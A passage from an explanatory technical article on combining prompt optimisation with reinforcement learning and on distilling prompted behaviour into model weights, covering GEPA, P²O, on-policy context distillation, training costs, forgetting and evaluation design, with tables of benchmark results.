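| Original | Original | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| Original | From joint training | 10.6% | – |
| From joint training | Original | 11.6% | 25.1% |
| From joint training | Optimised for the original model | 17.9% | – |
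| From joint training | From joint training | 21.2% | 43.1% |
| From RL alone | Original | 16.4% | 38.1% |
| From RL alone | Optimised after RL | 19.3% | 39.3% |

(The first row comes from the main experiments. The other HoVer-hard scores come from the separate test on 221 problems, so they differ slightly from the best-checkpoint scores. The other CodeIO scores are from about step 650.)

On HoVer-hard, the weights alone gained 9 points and the prompt alone gained 8, while the two together gained 18.6, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. On CodeIO, the jointly trained weights gained only 2.3 points with the original prompt but more than 20 with the prompt optimised alongside them.

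A jointly trained model depends on its prompt. Without it, the model scores about 5 points lower on HoVer-hard and 13 points lower on CodeIO than a model trained with RL alone. A prompt optimised for the original model isn't an adequate substitute, as switching to one lowered the HoVer-hard score from 21.2% to 17.9%. Anyone deploying a jointly trained model therefore has to store its prompt with the weights and pay to process it on every call.

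In mathematics, by contrast, training the weights produced almost all the gain, raising accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. The experiment started from a specially fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B-Base, because the standard Qwen3-8B already did very well on the mathematics problems. This version followed instructions less reliably, which plausibly explains why the prompts had less influence, but the experimenters didn't repeat the test with a model that follows instructions better.

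### Does the order matter?

Optimising the prompt once before RL did not improve the final score in these experiments. On CodeIO, RL reached 41.5% with a fixed GEPA prompt and 41.4% without it. On HoVer-hard, the scores were 19.3% and 19.7%. The prompt gave the model a large head start, but the model eventually learned the same things from the rewards during RL.

Searching longer for the initial prompt didn't help on HoVer-hard. RL ended at 18.5% when the GEPA search before it used as many scored attempts as joint training did over all 300 steps, compared with 18.7% after a standard search. Joint training's advantage therefore doesn't come simply from more prompt search.

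Ziems and colleagues did find a benefit from optimising the prompt first, possibly because their RL runs were shorter and a head start matters more when training stops early. They used 36,000 rollouts per run, compared with about 77,000 RL rollouts for the HoVer-hard run and 282,000 for the CodeIO run. Their prompt optimiser, RL recipe and tasks also differed, so training length may not be the whole explanation.

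Optimising the prompt after RL worked better on HoVer-hard, where it raised the RL model's score from 16.4% to 19.3%, compared with 21.2% for joint training. The remaining 1.9-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because randomness in the sampled answers alone gives it a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, and each score comes from one training run. On CodeIO the gap was 3.8 points.

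Revising the prompts less often reduced the benefit of joint training, as expected if joint training helps because the prompts are updated as the model changes. Running GEPA every 48 steps instead of every six lowered the CodeIO score from 42.8% to 39.9% and the HoVer-hard score from 22.9% to 20.4%, close to the results of RL alone. The longer interval also cut GEPA's share of all rollouts about sevenfold, so a user with a tight budget might choose an interval between the two.

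Adding written reflection to RL isn't enough by itself to improve results. The experimenters also tested LANPO, which shows the model a reflection on its own earlier attempts at the same problem but has no prompt optimiser. It scored 18.0% on HoVer-hard and 37.9% on CodeIO, below RL alone on both. The experimenters implemented this competing method themselves, so its developers might have got higher scores.

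### What joint training costs

Counting steps makes joint training look cheaper than it is, because GEPA generates rollouts of its own. With a search every six steps, these added between 18% and 48% to the rollouts per step:

| Task | RL rollouts per step | Extra for GEPA | Steps saved to reach RL's best score | Total rollouts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 256 | 116 (45%) | 3.0 times fewer | 51% |
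| HoVer-hard | 256 | 123 (48%) | 3.0 times fewer | 51% |
| Mathematics | 512 | 92 (18%) | 1.4 times fewer | 16% |

The calls to GPT-5.2 cost less than $10 per training run. The extra time is a bigger drawback. On CodeIO, an average step took 329 seconds with joint training, about twice RL's 163. Since joint training needed a third of the steps, it would still have reached RL's best score in about two-thirds of the time. On mathematics, it saved so few steps that it would have been about 40% slower than RL if each step took twice as long, though the paper doesn't report the time for that task.

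Reusing GEPA's rollouts for RL can save some computation. GEPA has already tested its chosen prompts on some of the problems that come up in the next six steps, so RL can train on those attempts instead of generating new ones. On HoVer-hard, reused rollouts made up about 17,000 of the 77,000 RL rollouts and cut the average RL step from 66 to 47 seconds without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Those times exclude the GEPA searches.

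E-SPL has lower overhead because it doesn't test prompts separately. It added about 20% to the time per step, mostly because RL had to wait for the reflecting model to finish.

### Creating the first reward

A prompt can be especially useful when the model never succeeds and RL has nothing to reinforce. The clearest example is the path-finding task on which RL alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to list all 20 points on a path, and a single mistake reduced the reward to zero. Choosing one of the 25 branches at random would have been right 4% of the time, but the model did worse because it tended to favour a wrong one.

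Joint training began to earn a measurable reward after about 50 steps. The text feedback showed where a proposed path failed, and GEPA used it to write better instructions. The early prompts solved only a few problems, but this gave RL enough reward to start learning. If a prompt raises the success rate from zero to 5%, for example, about 11 of the 32 groups in each step will contain a success, instead of none.

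Fifty steps amount to 12,800 RL rollouts. About eight GEPA searches, each limited to 960 scored attempts, would add up to 7,700 more. Even including the searches, joint training needed about a third of the 64,000 rollouts that RL alone used before improving.

The result shows that a prompt can supply the first successes, but not that RL needs prompt optimisation to find them, since RL eventually improved without it. Joint training also had the advantage of text feedback and GPT-5.2, which RL alone lacked. A reward for getting part of the path right might have helped RL in a similar way.

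### Prompts as temporary help for hard problems

Lu and colleagues also use prompts to produce successes on hard problems, but their final model works without them. Their method, P²O, treats a problem as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeds. After each pass through the training set, GEPA searches for prompts that help the current model solve these problems. On the next pass, the model attempts the hard problems with the new prompts and the rest without them.

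When a prompt helps the model reach a successful answer, P²O removes the prompt and changes the weights to make that answer more likely in response to the original question, so the model learns to produce it without help.

In one example, the model had to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. It placed three on a plane and the fourth on top, and answered 1 + √2. An evolved prompt instructed it to consider regular polyhedra and gave the distance from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. The model then found the right answer, 1 + √6/2. The prompt nearly gave away the solution, but the test benchmarks contain different problems, which the model answers without prompts.

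Some words in a prompted answer may make little sense without the prompt. P²O therefore compares each token's probability with and without the prompt, and skips the token if its probability without the prompt is less than a hundredth of its probability with it, or more than ten times as large. For example, P²O trains on a token whose probability is 50% with the prompt and 2% without it, but would skip the token if the 2% were 0.2%.

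Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-5K, a set of 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, and averaged its accuracy over six other benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% |
| GRPO, 6 attempts per problem | 54.8% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts, matching P²O's total rollouts | 54.9% |
| GRPO, 12 attempts | 54.7% |
| DAPO, which replaces groups that give no signal | 51.6% |
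| P²O with one round of reflection instead of GEPA | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers from a stronger model, Kimi-K2 | 50.1% |
| P²O, with Kimi-K2 as the reflecting model | 58.5% |
| P²O, with the original Qwen3-4B as the reflecting model | **63.0%** |

P²O gained 8.2 points with a third more rollouts, while doubling GRPO's attempts made no difference. On AIME 2024, P²O's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 33.8% for GRPO. P²O beat six-attempt GRPO by 3.9 to 6.1 points in all five other combinations of model and training set.

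The size of these gains is uncertain because GRPO's results varied a lot. On another set of 5,000 problems, DeepScaler-5K, GRPO scored 60.5% with six attempts per problem but only 56.4% with eight. That drop is almost as large as P²O's 4.2-point lead on the same set. Repeated runs would show how much of the variation is luck. P²O's lead in all six comparisons is better evidence that it helps than the size of any one lead.

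The prompts did restore a training signal for some groups that had given none. After the first pass, the model failed all six new attempts at 559 of the 1,980 problems marked as hard. With prompts, it solved 202 of the 559 at least once in six attempts. That count overstates the prompts' effect, since six more attempts without prompts would probably have produced some successes too. The model had already learned to solve many of the "hard" problems by the end of the first pass, so its success rate over all 1,980 was 47.7% even without prompts. The prompts raised it to 53.0%.

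Training on the original question was essential. In a test on DeepScaler-5K, P²O scored 65.2% with this step, but 55.6% when the model trained with the prompts still in place. The lower score was nearly 5 points below GRPO, because the model had come to rely on prompts that were missing from the test. Skipping the unusual tokens mattered less. It raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 2.4 to 3.4 points, but had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B and lowered the best DeepMath-5K result from 64.2% to 63.0%.

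A stronger reflecting model didn't lead to a better final model. In the DeepMath-5K runs without token skipping, Qwen3-4B solved 24.4% of a sample of hard problems on average with Kimi-K2's first set of prompts, compared with 16.2% with the prompts it wrote for itself. Yet the model trained with Kimi-K2's prompts finished at 57.9%, and the one trained with its own at 64.2%. Lu and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2's prompts led to answers too far from what Qwen3-4B could produce unaided, so it learned less from them. The evidence for this is thin, because on the other three training sets the two versions finished within 1.2 points of each other.

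## Can prompted behaviour be moved into a smaller model, and how is that tested?

*P²O* trains a model to give prompted answers without the prompt. The same method can move the behaviour a prompt produces in a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. In published tests, the trained models have usually recovered most of what the prompt added, and occasionally more. Whether this works better than training the small model with RL is less clear, because the main experiments don't compare the two with equal compute.

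### Learning to answer without the prompt

Context distillation means training a model to behave without a prompt the way that it, or another model, behaves with the prompt. The model being trained is the student, and the model that sees the prompt is the teacher. They can start as copies of the same model. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022).

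In the older form, the teacher reads the prompt and a question and writes an answer. The student sees only the question, and training adjusts its weights so that its token probabilities at each point in that answer are close to the teacher's. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that this approach is weak because the student is trained only on the teacher's text, but in use has to continue its own. After one bad step, it may be halfway through an answer that the teacher would almost never have started, and its training hasn't prepared it to recover.

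On-Policy Context Distillation (OPCD), the method of Ye and colleagues, therefore has the student write the answers. A training method is on-policy if the model learns from outputs that it has itself produced. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of questions and let the student answer them without the prompt.
2. Give the teacher the prompt, the question and the student's answer. The teacher writes nothing. It only calculates, at each position in the answer, how likely it finds each possible next token.
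3. Measure how far the student's probabilities at each position are from the teacher's.
4. Change the student's weights to reduce the average distance.

Write x for the question, c for the prompt, y for the student's answer and y_<t for the part of the answer before token t. With S for the student's probabilities and T for the teacher's, the loss is:

L = E[ (1/|y|) × Σ_t KL( S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

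This gives the student separate feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. It also needs no correct answers or scoring program. To reduce computation, OPCD compares only the student's 256 most probable tokens at each position.

The teacher's weights normally stay frozen. When Ye and colleagues updated the teacher along with the student, training became unstable. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with an updated one.

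### What reverse and forward KL penalise

The KL divergence from p to q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens, and swapping p and q changes the result. OPCD uses reverse KL, where p is the student and q is the teacher, while the older form uses forward KL, where the roles are swapped.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1:

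reverse KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

forward KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.)

Reverse KL is higher here because the student often picks a token that the teacher considers unlikely. If the teacher's probability for the second token fell from 0.1 to 0.001, reverse KL would rise to 2.76 nats, while forward KL would rise only to 0.69. Forward KL penalises the student most for rarely picking tokens that the teacher often picks. If the teacher splits its probability equally between two good tokens and the student picks the first 99% of the time, forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64.

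The difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. Forward KL pushes the student to cover all the teacher's options, which can lead it to give some probability to poor tokens. With reverse KL, the student can concentrate on one good option and ignore the others. This is sensible for a medical question with one right answer, but may be a bad choice for a task that needs variety.

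Compared with the older form, OPCD changes both the model that writes the answers and the direction of the KL divergence. The experiments vary both at once, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### How much of the prompt's benefit survives?

Ye and colleagues tested OPCD on two system prompts that another optimiser, MetaSPO, had produced. One was for multiple-choice medical questions, and the other was for deciding whether a statement is harmful. The teacher and student were the same size, and each test had 500 questions:

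| Task | Model | Original | With the prompt | Ordinary distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | **76.3%** |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | **76.7%** |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | **62.3%** |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | **83.3%** | 83.1% |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | **79.6%** |
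| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | **78.1%** |

OPCD beat ordinary distillation in five of the six cases. Some margins are only one or two points, which could easily be chance on 500 questions, but the results mostly point the same way, so a real advantage is likely. Training took only 50 steps of 128 answers each, or 6,400 answers, about a quarter of the 24,000 rollouts that GRPO used on HotpotQA.

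The method can also distil lessons that a model has written for itself. Qwen3-8B solved 30 mathematics problems and wrote general advice after each one, without feedback on whether its answer was right. Putting this advice in the prompt raised accuracy on new problems from 75.0% to 77.6%, and distilling it into the weights raised accuracy to 79.7%. Writing the advice was necessary, since putting the old solutions in the prompt instead lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5% in a separate check on validation problems.

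### How can a student beat its own prompt?

In every row of the table, the distilled model scored higher than the same model with the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the lead was almost 10 points. A distilled model that copied the prompted one perfectly would get the same score, so the gain must come either from an imperfect copy that happens to be better or from the way the experimenters measured it.

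Ye and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra data, because the student is trained on questions that the prompted model had not seen. But the student learns only the teacher's probabilities for those questions, not the right answers. This could plausibly help if the prompted model follows its instructions on most questions but not all. Over thousands of questions, the student could learn the usual behaviour and apply it more consistently than its teacher does.

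The safety results for Llama-3.2-3B fit this idea. Its original score of 30.7% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so many of its answers were probably in a form the scorer couldn't use. Learning to answer in the right form every time would raise the score even if the model got no better at judging what is harmful.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found a much smaller advantage for the student. They built on the same code and used the same data splits, but optimised a separate prompt for each model. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.0% originally, 73.2% with its prompt and 74.8% after on-policy distillation, so the better prompt had removed most of the student's lead.

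The distilled student beat its own prompted version in only four of the 14 combinations of task and models tested. Two of those wins came from the two combinations with a larger teacher. In the other 12, where the teacher and student were the same model, the student won twice and usually finished about 2 points behind. Distillation is therefore likely to come close to the prompt's score but not exceed it.

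The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the disagreement. In their experiments with written advice, Ye and colleagues saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy. This favours the student, because there was no similar selection for the prompted model. The game tests had only 128 games, so a score of 38% has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the best of 25 checkpoints could be several points too high by luck. Wang and colleagues averaged the last three checkpoints, which largely avoids this problem.

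Distillation can also make a model worse. Qwen3-8B originally scored 71.2% on the medical questions and 71.4% with its prompt, so there was almost nothing to transfer, and the distilled model scored 69.3%. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, a prompt raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's win rate from 65.6% to 75.8%, but the distilled model won only 63.8%.

### From a larger teacher to a smaller student

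A teacher larger than its student contributes its greater ability as well as the prompt. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write advice on mathematics problems, then used the same model, with that advice in its prompt, to teach students of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters through OPCD. All three students improved, but putting the advice directly in the prompts of the two smaller models could lower their accuracy.

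They conclude that advice works best for the model that wrote it. A tip such as looking for a repeating pattern in modular arithmetic is useful only to a model that can carry it out. The length of the advice may also have mattered, because it could run to 16,384 tokens. With OPCD, the small model only has to learn from how the larger model responds to the advice, so it doesn't have to read or interpret the advice itself.

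Wang and colleagues provide figures for a similar transfer, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to Qwen3-1.7B. The prompts contained guidance on how to play each game, and the table shows win rates:

| Model | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B student, original | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B student, with the prompt | 27.3% | 10.9% |
| 1.7B student, distilled | 51.0% | 73.4% |
| 4B teacher, without the prompt | 5.5% | 65.6% |
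| 4B teacher, with the prompt | 43.0% | 75.8% |

The Sokoban result is good evidence that prompted behaviour can move into a smaller model. Giving the prompt directly to the small model didn't help, and the teacher played very poorly without it, so the student can hardly have learned its skill from the teacher's unprompted play. The student also finished 8 points above the prompted teacher. The FrozenLake result is harder to interpret. The teacher already won 65.6% of games without the prompt, so most of the student's improvement may have come from copying a better player. Distilling the 4B model without its prompt would have settled this.

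Advice from a larger model sometimes harms a smaller one, but it can also help. In the *RLPE* experiments, prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised gpt-oss-20b's scores on all four benchmarks. Testing advice on the model that will use it is an easy precaution. The method in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) does this by generating several candidate prompts and using a validation set to choose among them. But the P²O runs with Kimi-K2's prompts suggested that a prompt that helps a small model isn't necessarily a good one to distil.

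Increasing the teacher's size also brings diminishing returns. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on medical and scientific questions with teachers of 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The student improved when the teacher went from 3B to 14B, but gained less when it went from 14B to 32B.

The student's size can limit the transfer too. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-4B left a 1.7B student well short of its teacher. A student of the same size as its teacher came close to the teacher's score or passed it when the teacher had received further RL training. The paper's own method also checks whether the student's answers are right, and uses this to decide which of the teacher's signals to follow more closely. With this check, a smaller student could outperform its larger teacher. So copying alone may not be enough for a smaller student to match its teacher,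 and adding some reward can help.

Distillation can also combine several prompts in one model. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trains a separate soft prompt for each task. The model with that soft prompt then serves as the teacher for the task's questions. The student learns from all the teachers and afterwards works without the prompts.

### Pipelines that prompt a large model and train a small one

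Companies usually use a simpler process, in which they improve a large model's prompt, run the model on many examples, and train a smaller model on the outputs. Shopify describes a full version in which it optimises the system prompts of frontier models, collects training data from live traffic and simulated conversations, and trains smaller models with supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and GRPO. Shopify reports that the smaller models can match the frontier model's behaviour, and in some cases exceed it, at a much lower serving cost.

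DSPy's *Tutorial* on fine-tuning a classifier reports a small test on Banking77, using all 77 categories. In a January 2025 run, GPT-4o-mini with DSPy's standard, unoptimised prompt classified 55 of 100 test queries correctly. It then generated reasoning and a category for each of 500 unlabelled queries. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, trained on these outputs, classified 51 of the test queries correctly.

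When the tutorial used the correct labels to discard GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers before training, the small model got 85 right. A student can beat its teacher this way because it trains only on the teacher's correct answers. If GPT-4o-mini was right as often on the training queries as on the test, the filter kept about 275 of its 500 answers. But the comparison leaves out a small model trained directly on the 500 correct labels, which may have mattered much more than the teacher's reasoning.

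Many pipelines distil a judge, meaning a model that grades other outputs. Judges are good candidates because they do one narrow task a great many times:

- *How2Everything* (2026) needed to grade instructions for everyday procedures. GPT-5 cost about $15 per 7,000 examples. Qwen3-8B, trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's annotations, agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a separate set and with the majority of human graders on 80.5%. At the quoted rate, the annotations would have cost about $156.
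- *SAGE* (2026) first calibrated OpenAI's o3 against decisions by human experts on search results, then distilled it into a model with 8 billion parameters. Running o3 costs 92 times as much as running the small judge, and human grading costs at least 154 times as much.
- Dropbox uses a prompted judge to train its search system. According to Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, the company tunes the judge's prompt on a small set of human labels. The judge then writes hundreds of thousands or even millions of labels, which train the model that ranks search results.

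*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes the prompt optimisation at Dropbox. GEPA's *Showcase*, a collection of success stories on the optimiser's own website, reports that GEPA cut the judge's normalised squared error from 8.83 to 4.86 with the model gpt-oss-120b. With the smaller gemma-3-12b, it reports a drop in error from 46.88 to 17.26 and in badly formatted outputs from 40% to under 3%. These figures measure the judge, not the search model trained on its labels. A more accurate judge should produce a better search model, but the figures don't show how much better.

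The same page describes a much larger use at Microsoft, where GEPA optimised the prompt of a Qwen3-30B judge on about 2,000 human labels. The judge helped filter web pages about code down to 233 billion tokens of training data for MAI-Thinking-1. The prompt affects the new model only through the selection of its training data.

### Distillation stops short of joint training

A student model trained only to copy a prompted teacher gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct. *Learning, Fast and Slow* tested how much this matters. The teacher was a model with fixed weights, given a prompt that had evolved during joint training. The student was the same model without the prompt, trained only on the reverse-KL loss.

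*Learning, Fast and Slow* reports that the student's score on HoVer rose above the prompted model's but levelled off well below that of joint training. The likely cause is a weak teacher, since the original model scored only 10.6% on HoVer-hard with a prompt from joint training. A student can't learn much by copying a teacher that usually fails, whereas joint training also rewards the attempts that succeed.

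The result covers one task and one model, and it doesn't rule out using distillation before RL. *OPD Before RL* proposes this to give RL a better starting point. This could be particularly useful for a small model that would otherwise have few successes for RL to reward.

### What happens when the prompt comes back?

A distilled model may still receive the prompt that was distilled into it, for example because a company keeps the prompt for its other instructions. Wang and colleagues found that this often lowers accuracy, even though repeating the prompt should make little difference if the model has already learned its contents. They call this effect context-induced degradation.

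They place 8 of their 14 combinations in this category. The table shows seven of the 14, including some where accuracy didn't fall. The last column gives the share of the student's correct answers that became wrong when the prompt returned:

| Task | Student | Without the prompt | With the prompt restored | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
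| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1% | 75.0% | 10.8% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B teacher | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B teacher | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% |

Accuracy fell by more than 2 points in five of the eight combinations, and by 1.1 points or less in the other three. The large drops are worrying, but the "8 of 14" count doesn't show how much the drops varied. Each result also comes from a single training run.

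The fall in accuracy is a better measure of harm than the last column, which exaggerates it in some rows. In the mathematics test, the student lost 15.9% of its correct answers, yet its accuracy barely changed, so it must have gained about as many. The models sampled their answers at random in mathematics and the games, so some correct answers would become wrong on any second attempt. On FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B-Instruct won 52.6% of games with the prompt restored. If its wins with and without the prompt were unrelated, it would lose 47.4% of the games it had previously won, more than the 41.2% in the table.

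Distillation can make the student perform worse when it is given the prompt. Training changes the weights that process the prompt, but the loss is computed only on the student's outputs without it. Joint training, by contrast, produces models that do worse when their prompt is missing.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss. The student processes the same answer with and without the prompt, and the new term penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities. It treats the unprompted probabilities as fixed, so it pulls the prompted ones towards them. This requires one extra pass through the model per training step. The method reduced the share of correct answers lost in 12 of the 14 combinations, and raised Llama-3.2-3B's medical score with the prompt restored from 65.3% to 75.3%.

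The extra term can hurt performance when the prompt is still useful. With the prompt restored, the 1.7B student won 86.5% of FrozenLake games after ordinary distillation, but only 70.1% after training with the extra term. The term had made the prompted model more like the weaker unprompted one.

### What should an evaluation compare?

A single before-and-after score can't show whether distillation was worth doing. A sound evaluation would include most of these versions, all on the same held-out questions:

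| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained and unprompted | The starting point |
| Small model with the prompt | How much a prompt achieves without training |
| Small model, distilled | The result of distillation |
| Small model, RL-trained with equal compute | Whether learning from rewards works better |
| Teacher with the prompt | How much the student failed to copy |
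| Small model, distilled from the unprompted teacher | How much of the gain comes from the teacher's own ability |
| Small model, trained only on correct answers | How much the teacher's outputs add to the labels |
| Distilled model on other tasks | What it lost elsewhere |
| Distilled model with the prompt restored | Whether it still works if the prompt returns |

When a trained small model is compared with the same model given a prompt, the prompt should be one optimised for that model. The trained Llama-3.2-3B beat the prompted version by 9.9 points with one medical prompt and by 1.6 with another.

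*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows why the version trained only on correct answers is useful. It trained Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces from three commercial models. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the model scored 0.8% untrained, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the traces, so the traces clearly made the difference. On the harder MATH problems, the scores in the same order were 1.0%, 11.3%, and 12.1% to 16.3%. Most of that gain came without any teacher, which a comparison with only the untrained model would not have shown.

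Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet, because distillation also uses compute outside the training run. The 6,400 student answers in an OPCD run would be enough for only 25 steps of RL at the batch size used on HoVer-hard. RL was still near the start of its learning curve at that point, so distillation would probably win at that budget. But in one version of their mathematics experiment, Ye and colleagues first tested each of 300 sets of written advice on 1,000 problems to find the best. That took 300,000 attempts, nearly 50 times as many as the training used and more than the whole RL run on CodeIO. The student scored 80.9% after distillation with the chosen advice, compared with 79.7% with advice chosen at random. A fair test would count the compute used by the prompt search, the teacher and the student, and would compare the methods at several budgets.

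The score should measure how well the model does the job, not only how closely it copies the teacher. The small judge in *How2Everything* agreed with GPT-5 10 points more often than with the human majority, so agreement with the teacher alone would make it look better than it is. *SAGE* sets its target in terms of human agreement instead, aiming for a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.)

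The test should also let the model write answers as long as those it will give in use. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaur and colleagues which found that distilling a context could make reasoning models perform worse when they were allowed to think at length. Most of the system-prompt experiments limited answers to 512 tokens, so they wouldn't have detected this.

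## What else changes when weights rather than prompts are altered?

Changing a model's weights can affect everything the model does, whereas a prompt affects only the calls that include it. Deleting an optimised prompt restores the original model, but undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the original weights. A LoRA adapter is easier to undo because training it leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it restores the model unless the adapter has been merged into those weights.

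These side effects matter most when one model has to do several jobs or learn new ones later. A company that trains a model only to sort bank queries may not care whether the model gets worse at chemistry. Prompts and weights also differ in whether another model can use them and how easily a person can check what the model has learned.

### Drift and forgetting

Forgetting occurs when training a model on a new task makes it worse at tasks it could already do. Researchers often use drift, the KL divergence of the trained model from the original, as a warning sign of forgetting. To measure drift, they sample answers from the trained model, calculate each token's probability under both models, and average the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the original's.

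Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better than supervised fine-tuning, even when both did about equally well on the new task. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence measured on the new task. They explain that RL samples answers the model is already likely to give and shifts probability towards the better ones. Supervised training can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have written.

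Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that never fails. If the model instead learns to copy a teacher who always uses B, it also never fails, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

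*GFT* (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Supervised training produced the most drift and clearly lowered scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems, while GRPO largely preserved the model's earlier abilities. The rule has exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Qwen3 model trained on a larger Qwen3 model's answers beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark outside its training. A Gemma model trained on the same answers forgot much more, probably because those answers were less like its own. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. Low drift therefore suggests that a model has kept its earlier abilities, but confirming this requires testing it on the old tasks.

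Optimising prompts alongside the weights can reduce drift further. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, jointly trained models had up to 70% lower KL divergence than models trained with RL alone at the same reward, and 78% lower in a run with Qwen3-32B. On medical questions, Qwen3-4B drifted about a third as far as with RL alone, but OLMo-3-7B's divergence was only slightly lower, at 0.059 compared with 0.071. In mathematics there was no reduction, which the paper attributes to a starting model that followed instructions less reliably.

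Part of the reduction is expected because some of the new behaviour comes from the prompt. On the medical task, the experimenters measured drift without the optimised prompt but reward with it. The KL figure for that task therefore reflects how far the weights moved, so the complete system may behave less like the original than the figure suggests.

The paper's abstract also says that joint training leads to less forgetting, but this claim rests mostly on the KL figures, and the paper's direct tests don't show it. When the models were tested on other tasks without optimised prompts, joint training and RL did about equally well. In a run that trained on HoVer, then CodeIO, then physics, every method tested finished with 44% to 46% on HoVer.

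### Learning a second task

A model can keep its old skills and still become harder to train, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. *Learning, Fast and Slow* tested this by training models on mathematics or physics, either with RL alone or with RL and prompt optimisation together, and then giving them all 400 steps of ordinary RL on HoVer-hard.

When the model trained with RL on mathematics was then trained on HoVer-hard, its score fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. The jointly trained model learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a model with no earlier training. The lack of successes to reward would explain why the RL-trained model never recovered, but not why its score fell. Drift is an unlikely cause of the fall, because mathematics was the one task on which RL and joint training had made the model drift equally far.

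The physics result is much less dramatic. The model trained with RL on physics reached 19.9% on HoVer-hard, compared with 24.2% for the jointly trained one. But RL on the original model had peaked at 19.7% in the main experiments, so the physics training doesn't seem to have done much harm.

RL also stalled on the second task of the three-task run. The experimenters tried several remedies, and these were the CodeIO scores at the end:

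| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 20.4% |
| RL, with a fifth of each batch taken from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| RL, with a penalty on drift from the original model | 20.2% |
| RL, with a prompt optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Joint training | 40.6% |

Neither rehearsing old tasks nor penalising drift helped, although the experimenters report only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have worked better. A new prompt for each task recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the prompt helped mainly by specifying what the new task required, and that limiting drift mattered less.

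RL stalled on CodeIO again when physics came first and HoVer last, scoring 23.8% against 37.1% for joint training. But RL then beat joint training on HoVer, 49.0% to 45.6%. In a series of six smaller puzzles with Qwen3-4B, RL learned each task within its 100 steps, and joint training was only 4.5 points better on average. Loss of plasticity is a risk in repeated RL, but it doesn't happen every time. A team can avoid it by training a separate adapter for each task from the original weights, but must then store several adapters and choose the right one for each request.

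### Do optimised prompts work on other models?

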